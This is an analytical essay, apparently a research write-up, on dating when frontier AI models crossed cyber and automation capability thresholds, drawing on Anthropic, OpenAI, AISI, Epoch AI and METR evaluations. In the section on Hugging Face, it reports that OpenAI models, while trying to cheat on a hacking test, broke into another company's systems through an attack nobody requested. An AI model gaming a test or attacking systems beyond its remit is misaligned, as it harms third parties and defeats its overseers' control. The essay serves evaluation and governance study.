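Finding a flaw in software is a different skill from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws nobody had known about, in every major operating system and web browser. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to write exploits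 overnight and had working ones the next morning.

Anthropic's greatest concern was the model's ability to build complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026), which also names this ability as a primary reason for the careful rollout. Anthropic said explicitly that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. Its conclusions on the thresholds that the policy does contain were mixed.

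| Threshold in Anthropic's policy | Conclusion on Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | hard to be confident either way; strong safeguards applied |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | not crossed |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | applies, as it does to some earlier models |
| Automated research | not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

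The conclusion on known weapons is weaker than the "likely crossed" in the unofficial summary of Anthropic's threat categories. April 2026 is therefore an unreliable upper bound on the crossing date for that threshold, and the fourteen-month range that began with Sonnet 3.7 may have no upper bound.

The conclusion on automated research depends on how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. Under the square-root rule in the earlier invented example, that would double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain, or about a 40-fold increase in productivity. This implies an exponent of about 0.19 instead of 0.5, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress only about 1.3-fold.

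### The dates on record

| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An early version enters widespread use inside Anthropic | 24 February |
| Anthropic finishes evaluating the final version | between 24 February and 7 April |
| Anthropic announces the model and gives partners access | 7 April |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use | 9 June |

Staff had the model for 42 days before the public heard of it, and for 105 days before the public could use anything similar. Fable 5 also came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its release also has more than one date. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reported on 4 July that Anthropic had "re-deployed" the model worldwide, which suggests that at least some users had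 lost access after the launch.

The model could have gained a given hacking ability before or after 24 February, because Anthropic kept training it during those 42 days. Opus 4.6's poor record with Firefox doesn't establish a secure earliest date either. It shows that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability, but a checkpoint of Mythos Preview may already have had it when Anthropic ran those tests.

### What the UK's testers found

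The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. The main one, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed all of them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

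The network was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack systems like this one, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts rather than the industrial equipment.

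The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, which completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 on the first attack could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time if both checkpoints had the same success rate. Completing the second attack is better evidence of a real gain.

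According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an 11 June review of the public evidence, the stronger checkpoint was the one that Project Glasswing's partners received on 7 April. So the ability AISI reported in May already existed by 7 April, and AISI's April results describe an older version. Using publication dates would place the first success on the second network weeks too late.

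### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. It adapted a method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on a common scale. In its usual form, the expected score of model m on test b is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap.

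Epoch AI then compared the models with a straight-line trend in the index since early 2025. Call the line θ = α + βt, where t is time. A model with ability θ and release date t₀ is ahead of trend by

(θ − α)/β − t₀.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the old trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have appeared around November 2026, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

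The estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but the pace may already have been changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months. If progress was already accelerating, extending the earlier trend in a straight line makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it was. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fit the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but he thought that developers' renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in the trend.

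The measured lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the choice of tests. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on some older benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not show how far ahead it was. Much of the measured jump came from a few harder tests. Some comparisons also used the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and this explains part of the public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

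I would trust the direction of Epoch AI's result more than the figure of seven months.

Neither one gives the date of a crossing, because no point on the index marks a threshold. A model's position relative to the trend doesn't show whether it has crossed a threshold, since that also depends on how demanding the threshold is.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, and no benchmark was hard enough to build a trend from. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers reportedly already used AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier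 models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

Models would therefore cross a threshold for finding flaws before one for exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had already found 112 real bugs in Firefox, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes models from throughout 2025 as having sophisticated hacking abilities.

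| What counts as crossing | Date for Anthropic, on the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding real flaws in well-tested software | before Mythos Preview |
| Reliably writing exploits for browser flaws | by 7 April 2026 |
| Completing AISI's 32-step attack | by 7 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical level | unsettled |

### Did it meet OpenAI's top level?

Anthropic covers hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with California law. The framework defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which compares it with earlier models but doesn't set a level that a later model could meet.

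Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days, from minor to severe, and write working exploits for them "without human intervention", across many critical systems that are in real use and hardened against attack. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

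The case that Mythos Preview qualified rests mainly on the first route. Operating systems and browsers are critical systems by any normal standard, and Carlini and colleagues reported zero-day exploits in all the major ones. With no human help after the first request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine. It also hijacked ten fully patched open-source programs.

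The case against depends on the words "hardened" and "without human intervention". The FreeBSD flaw was in code where the usual protections happened not to apply. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that contains an attack. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had no working remote exploit, though it wrote several for people who already had an account on the machine. Staff worked with the model to extend one of its browser exploits into a complete attack. Outside testers found that an early version of the model could not break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

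There is much less evidence for the second route. AISI's networks were not hardened, and the closest public evidence is its December result on a hardened network, which concerns OpenAI's Astra models.

Mythos Preview was probably Critical if "many hardened systems" is read loosely, and probably not if it is read strictly. The fairest conclusion is that the public evidence cannot rule out a Critical rating. Some of that evidence should improve as Anthropic releases details it has withheld. When it announced the model, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so it held back the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the documents containing them. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its fingerprint and confirm that the exploit existed by 7 April.

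### Anthropic's date, the field's date and the public's date

Let Cᵢ be the crossing date for developer i, with a bracket from Lᵢ to Rᵢ. The field crosses when the first developer does, so its crossing date is the smallest of the Cᵢ, and

min Lᵢ < C(field) ≤ min Rᵢ.

One correct "at or above" verdict from any developer is enough to set the latest date by which the field crossed the threshold. Setting the earliest possible date requires a "below" verdict from every developer that might plausibly have crossed, and the oldest of the developers' latest verdicts determines that date. If three companies last found their best models below the threshold in November, March and May, the earliest possible date is November. If a fourth such company publishes nothing, no earliest date can be set.

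OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the first model from any developer to reach that level did so by then. If Mythos Preview also met the definition of Critical, this latest possible date for the field would move 147 days earlier, to 7 April. OpenAI's own crossing date would not change.

The public's date is the first day on which outsiders can use the ability. Project Glasswing's partners could use it from 7 April, but only for cybersecurity work. Fable 5 reached ordinary users in June, but its safeguards were meant to block dangerous hacking tasks, so a user might have had to get round them first. For a lower threshold, the public's date could depend on another company's model, since GPT-5.5 completed AISI's first network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos Preview.

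These dates matter for different decisions. A developer needs to know when its own model crosses a threshold to decide when to protect it from theft and from misuse by staff. A hospital or bank deciding how quickly to patch its systems cares more about when attackers could get the ability from any developer's model.

Unreleased models make the public's estimate of the field's date late. If the public learns of developer i's crossing after a delay dᵢ, the earliest crossing it can know about is

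min(Cᵢ + dᵢ) ≥ min Cᵢ.

If the verdicts are right, the recorded date can only be too late. If Mythos Preview had the relevant ability on 24 February, the delay was 42 days, and it would have been longer if Anthropic had not announced a model it wasn't selling. If the company had said nothing until it released Fable 5, the delay would have been 105 days. Its scaling policy would not necessarily have required it to disclose sooner. The July version requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but the rule does not cover hacking.

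Release delays also affect Epoch AI's trend, which uses public models. If every developer held its models back for the same length of time, the whole trend line would shift and Mythos Preview would still be seven months ahead. If developers hold back their strongest models for longer than before, the trend line falls further behind the models they have in-house.

The public can credit the wrong developer with crossing a threshold first. If one company crosses it in January but doesn't disclose this until June, while another crosses it in March and announces it in April, the public will believe from April to June that the second company was first, and will date the first crossing at least two months too late.

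## OpenAI's Astra, 2026: the gap between two tested models

None of the earlier cases produced a firm date by which a developer had crossed a threshold. OpenAI supplied one on 1 September 2026, when it concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking. By 26 June, it had judged an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be below that threshold. Going by the published dates, the crossing therefore happened within a 67-day window, or a 41-day window if Astra already had the ability when OpenAI tested it in early August.

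Both widths assume that Sol was OpenAI's best model when the company tested it, which is doubtful. Neither measures how quickly OpenAI noticed the new ability, because the company has not published a finding that any version of Astra was below the threshold.

### Two ways to be Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by meeting either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires it to write working exploits, without human intervention, for unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The attack condition requires it to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

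OpenAI defines neither "many" nor "hardened", so it is unclear whether two systems, such as a browser and an operating system, would be enough or whether it would take ten. Hardened software has added defences that make its flaws difficult to exploit, but almost all major software has some, and their strength varies with the version and the settings. The High level, one step down, covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so the border between the two levels depends partly on what counts as "reasonably" hardened.

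On 1 September, OpenAI also described the threshold more loosely, as finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed one hint a day would fit that description but not a strict reading of "without human intervention". The crossing date is later under stricter readings, and under the strictest Astra may not have crossed the threshold at all.

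### The sequence

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treats as High for hacking |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners and rates it High but below Critical |
| 9 July | OpenAI repeats that verdict in a fuller account of its tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into another company's systems |
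| 6 August | OpenAI rates an updated Sol below Critical; that night it concludes that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces the conclusion about Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases it as GPT-6 Astra |

Even the August date differs between OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion "last night", but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the date as 7 August. The difference is trivial here but would matter if the bracket were only a few days wide.

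### The dates OpenAI left out

OpenAI has not said when it tested Sol. It published its first "below Critical" verdict in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, so the tests behind that verdict had finished by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes the main test. OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found promising flaws and got partway to exploiting some of them, but never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI blamed this mainly on poor judgement about which leads to pursue.

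There is no published start date for Astra's training either. Falcon Internet's company blog gives April 2026 as Astra's knowledge cutoff. If that is right, OpenAI was still training the model on new text in April or later. OpenAI later paused some of Astra's training for two weeks. The pause was over by 18 August, so the training must have begun by 4 August, and probably well before.

Some internal work with Astra was also under way by 7 August, because OpenAI said that day that it was pausing any such work that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted use before more staff could use Astra models for coding, again without giving dates.

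The most important unknown is whether OpenAI judged the same checkpoint in August and September. OpenAI attributed the firmer verdict to more evidence, which suggests the two versions were at least similar. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions, and it probably did not produce the model OpenAI released six days later. But OpenAI let some other Astra training continue in August, so the September version may have been more capable.

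OpenAI was clearer about the updated Sol. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August supplement, says that OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints and added no new training designed to improve hacking before the launch. A similar statement about Astra would strongly support the view that the September verdict also holds for August.

### Building the bracket

OpenAI's verdict on the updated Sol is a poor left end for the bracket. OpenAI judged that model below Critical on 6 August, hours before concluding that Astra might be above the threshold. Using the two verdicts as L and R would give a bracket of less than a day, but Astra already existed by then, and the updated Sol was the weaker model. OpenAI had also based its verdict on the updated Sol's similarity to the July version, not on a new attempt to exploit hardened software.

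The last usable "below" verdict is therefore the one from June. It was published on 26 June, so if the tests on Sol were run t days earlier, the left end is t days before 26 June.

The right end comes from the September verdict, because "cannot rule out" does not set one. If the September verdict also holds for the August checkpoint, Astra had the ability by 6 August, and

C ∈ (26 June − t, 6 August], a width of 41 + t days.

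If it holds only for the version judged in September, then

C ∈ (26 June − t, 1 September], a width of 67 + t days.

If OpenAI had finished testing Sol two weeks before publishing, the widths would be 55 and 81 days instead of 41 and 67. OpenAI also said it would keep testing Sol during the preview, and a decisive test as late as 9 July would reduce the widths to 28 and 54 days.

An outsider can spread probability across both brackets. Someone who accepts the September verdict and is 80% confident that the August checkpoint had the ability should put an 80% probability on the crossing having happened on or before 6 August and 20% on the 26 days after it.

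### The model that broke into Hugging Face

The left end has a more serious problem. In July, Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Astra was not involved. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

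OpenAI therefore had a model stronger than Sol by 21 July, when it disclosed the attack, and may have had it in June. If the prototype existed when OpenAI tested Sol, Sol's rating cannot set the left end, L, for the company as a whole. L would move back to an earlier model, such as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had also rated High but below Critical.

The prototype may even have crossed the threshold. The two models chose and carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, which resembles the attack condition. If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI had crossed the threshold by 21 July, at least 16 days before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

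This is possible, but the case for it is fairly weak. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical and has not published that designation for the prototype. It is unclear how well defended the systems were, and even an attack on reasonably hardened targets would count only as High. Epoch AI also argued that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack, so the incident does not necessarily mean that the prototype was far ahead of them.

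### What could have happened between the tests

The public record contains a verdict on Sol in June and then nothing on a stronger OpenAI model until August. The later model was much more capable. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran both on the same version of its benchmark of real software and hardware, as it reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also compared them on several tests of its own.

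| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| OpenAI's challenges on software like that in its internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. Suppose Astra was at Sol's level on 1 July and improved steadily until 5 August. If the threshold lay a quarter of the way up, Astra crossed it around 10 July, nearly four weeks before OpenAI concluded that it had. If the threshold lay three quarters of the way up, Astra crossed it around 27 July, ten days before OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI would have published the same verdicts in both cases.

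The two-week training pause could help outsiders estimate the crossing date a little better. A model is unlikely to gain an ability while nobody is training it, so Astra is less likely to have crossed the threshold on a day during the pause than on other days. But OpenAI has not given the exact dates, and the pause covered only some of Astra's training.

Whether Astra crossed the threshold in July matters because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models could use tools. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after concluding that the model might be Critical. If Astra had the ability in July, some work on a Critical model was probably done without protections that OpenAI later considered necessary.

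OpenAI could still narrow the bracket by testing old checkpoints. Suppose it had saved one a day for the 41 days to 6 August, and that the model never lost the ability once it gained it. OpenAI could test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that the result ruled out, and repeat. Since log₂ 41 is about 5.4, six tests would identify the first checkpoint with the ability. If each test took 41 hours, as OpenAI's browser assessment of Astra did, all six would take about ten days.

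This would be harder in practice, because a half-trained checkpoint may need extra work before it can use tools properly, and a single failed attempt may be bad luck. The search also requires fixed definitions of "many" and "hardened". Even so, it would use few resources and would show whether OpenAI had found the ability early or late.

### How good is the evidence for September's verdict?

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI doubted the result because the model might have learned about those flaws in training (contamination). In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

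OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation for the whole gap between the models. Some of the evidence must also date from August, because OpenAI could not have finished the test before the last of the 20 flaws became public.

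The expert assessments are the strongest evidence for the exploit condition because they used real software and required previously unknown flaws. Staff supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra compromised a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release. That took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took at most 12 hours to get from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

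The request to adapt the browser exploit doesn't seem to count as human intervention, except on a strict reading, because the experts gave Astra a new target and no help in reaching it. A stronger objection is that OpenAI described two successes in these assessments, which may not be enough to count as "many" systems.

Irregular's tests strengthen the evidence on number but raise doubts about hardening. Astra's successful attacks in those tests used unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, a much wider range. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published these results alongside its own verdict. If "hardened" means what Irregular means by "fully hardened", the two sets of results support different conclusions. The verdict is well supported if "hardened" has the looser meaning that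 OpenAI apparently uses.

OpenAI also retired the test it had used to rule out Critical for Sol, and relied on new benchmarks and the expert assessments for Astra. Astra had generous resources in those assessments, including up to 64 helper agents working in parallel. OpenAI has not reported giving Sol the same assessments, so part of the difference between "below" and "Critical" could come from better elicitation.

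### The AI Security Institute's test in December

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra under identical headings, which addresses part of this problem. It tested all three on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

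GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. These results imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 76%. Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If Sol also had 12 runs, its true success rate could be as high as 22% at the same confidence level.

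The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. This limits what the result shows about ordinary users of Astra, but switching them off was the right choice for dating the crossing, because the threshold concerns what the model can do.

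The result is good supporting evidence for the right end of the bracket. It concerns the attack condition, about which OpenAI had published less, and it comes from a tester with no product to sell. However, the successes are less impressive because there were no defenders and Astra had a head start, and success on one simulated network does not show that Astra would succeed against hardened targets in general.

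The result does not show whether the gap should end on 6 August or 1 September, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, not the early August checkpoint. We learn even less about the date from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, because a later model's success does not show what an earlier one could do.

Sol's failures are better evidence for the left end, because Sol failed even under easier conditions. If Sol had the same head start and still could not get in, it probably did not meet the attack condition, at least with AISI's tools. This partly addresses the concern that OpenAI had not tried hard enough with Sol in June. The failures are not evidence about the exploit condition, or about the prototype or early checkpoints of Astra, either of which could have crossed the threshold while Sol remained below it.

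### Caught within days, or at the first test?

Astra may have had the ability for weeks before the tests, so OpenAI's fast response to the results does not show that it caught the crossing almost as it happened. The company told the public the day after reaching its conclusion and paused work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

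OpenAI's announcement referred to its "latest" evaluations of Astra, which favours early detection because it suggests that there had been earlier ones. If OpenAI had tested an Astra checkpoint in late July and found it clearly below Critical, the bracket would start on that date and could shrink to a week or two. OpenAI may well have such a result, since developers usually run quick tests throughout training, but it has not published one.

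The dates alone are weak evidence that the crossing was detected early. If it was equally likely on each of the 41 days to 6 August, the chance that it fell in the last five is about 12%. The assumption of equal likelihood is arbitrary. A burst of training just before the tests would raise the chance, and the training pause might raise or lower it, depending on when the pause ended.

Astra's later performance also suggests that it was well past the threshold, at least if the threshold doesn't require reliable success. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's network in every run, so a weaker version could also have got in. A checkpoint that succeeded only 20% of the time would have a 93% chance of at least one success in 12 runs. If versions that weak existed before August, the ability to break into such a network probably appeared before OpenAI's tests. The argument is weaker if Astra improved a lot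 between August and its release.

OpenAI probably detected the ability in the first Astra checkpoint it fully tested, some time after an earlier checkpoint had gained it. The strongest evidence against this would be a dated "below" verdict on a July checkpoint. The field as a whole may have crossed the threshold even earlier, because the public evidence doesn't rule out that Claude Mythos Preview was already Critical in April.

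## Revised measurements and rewritten definitions: how an old date moves

The 67-day bracket for Astra holds only if the verdicts and the definition behind it don't change. Researchers may correct the way they measure models, or someone may retest an old model with better tools and find that it could do more than anyone had thought. These revisions change what we know about the crossing date, but not the date itself. Rewriting the definition creates a new threshold with its own crossing date, which may be months from the old one.

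### METR's time horizon and the two-hour line

The best-documented case of a corrected measurement is METR's time horizon, a measure of how well AI models work without help. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes people. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

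METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and hacking, and lets it try each one several times. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success p falls as the tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply the probability of success, p, falls as t grows. When t equals h, p is one half.

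In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after expanding its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and rewriting or re-timing some of the old tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14.

| Model | Old horizon in minutes (interval) | New horizon in minutes (interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
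| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Suppose a policy set its threshold at a horizon of two hours, similar to Anthropic's early policy, which used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. GPT-5 was the first model to pass on the old estimates, but o3 was the first on the new ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its results, dates the first measurement of o3 to 16 April 2025 and that of GPT-5 to 6 August. The re-estimate therefore moved the crossing date 112 days earlier, although neither model had changed.

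The new date could easily change, because o3 exceeded the two-hour threshold by only one minute. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve too shallow. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 1% cut would put o3 back below two hours and return the date to August.

A bracket based on the intervals reflects the uncertainty better than a single date. If a "below" verdict requires the whole interval to lie under two hours, the last model in the table to get one is Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. If an "at or above" verdict requires the whole interval to lie over two hours, the first is Opus 4.5, whose result METR added on 19 December. The bracket between those dates is about ten months wide. On the old estimates it had no end date, because the interval for Opus 4.5 began at 110 minutes. The larger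 set of tasks therefore improved the bracket more than the single date, which only moved from one model with an uncertain verdict to another.

### How far a correction moves the date

The effect of a correction depends on how fast models are improving. If the horizon doubles every T days and a correction multiplies every estimate by r, the trend passes any given line earlier by

T × log₂ r days.

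At METR's January figure of 131 days per doubling since 2023, a 20% cut in measured time horizons (r = 0.8) moves the date about 42 days later. The same error moves the date less when progress is faster, because models make up the difference sooner.

Errors larger than 20% are quite possible. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed times, since overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. METR's attempt to correct for this would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR warned readers not to put much weight on those numbers.

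ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at 131 days per doubling moves a crossing date by about five months either way. This makes thresholds hard to date, because a threshold is a fixed horizon length and METR knows the horizon lengths less precisely than the doubling time.

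Measuring tasks by how long they take people can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range needs only a small improvement to pass 10-minute and 25-minute thresholds at almost the same time, so estimates of when it passed either one should be treated as very uncertain.

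Estimates for Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon in March, show how much can depend on an analyst's ordinary choices. METR's corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, but using only its private tasks gave 7 hours 11 minutes, so whether the model passed an eight-hour threshold depends on which of two reasonable analyses is used. METR also found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. METR had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the long end of the curve.

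Requiring a higher success rate moves the date further than any of these corrections. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was only about 70 minutes. Under a policy that required two hours at 80%, it would have been below the threshold in February 2026, ten months after o3 arguably passed two hours at 50%.

METR acknowledged that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". So part of the 112-day shift came from a small change of definition. METR made this easy to see by publishing both sets of estimates and the underlying data.

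### Where the measure stands now

METR (2026) reported that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated by February 2026. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So for several months nobody could use the chart to say when a model had passed, for example, 24 hours.

METR published a longer and more open-ended set of tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier estimates fairly well. At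 that rate, the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 in February would grow to about 46 hours by Astra's release in September. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer that defined its threshold by time horizon alone could therefore record a crossing well before its models could do a researcher's whole job.

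Newsroom America also mentioned a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Anthropic's research threshold specifies a speed-up of that size, and the company thought it had not reached it in July. But "might" means only that the study could not rule out such a speed-up, so it does not establish a date by which Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

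### Testing an old model again

A model's score also depends on elicitation. METR first tries each new model on a small practice set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It also checks that the model had a large enough budget and looks for runs in which the model cheated. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, and a rushed tester might skip much of it.

METR made a rare direct comparison when it changed its testing software, running the same models on the same tasks in Vivaria, its old system, and Inspect, an open-source one from the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 and 78. METR attributed the significantly better scores in Vivaria to the scaffold and prompts. With a threshold of 90 minutes, o3 would have been above it in Vivaria and below it in Inspect. Vivaria didn't always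 give the higher result, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher horizon in Inspect, and on the enlarged set of tasks o3's results were nearly the same in both systems.

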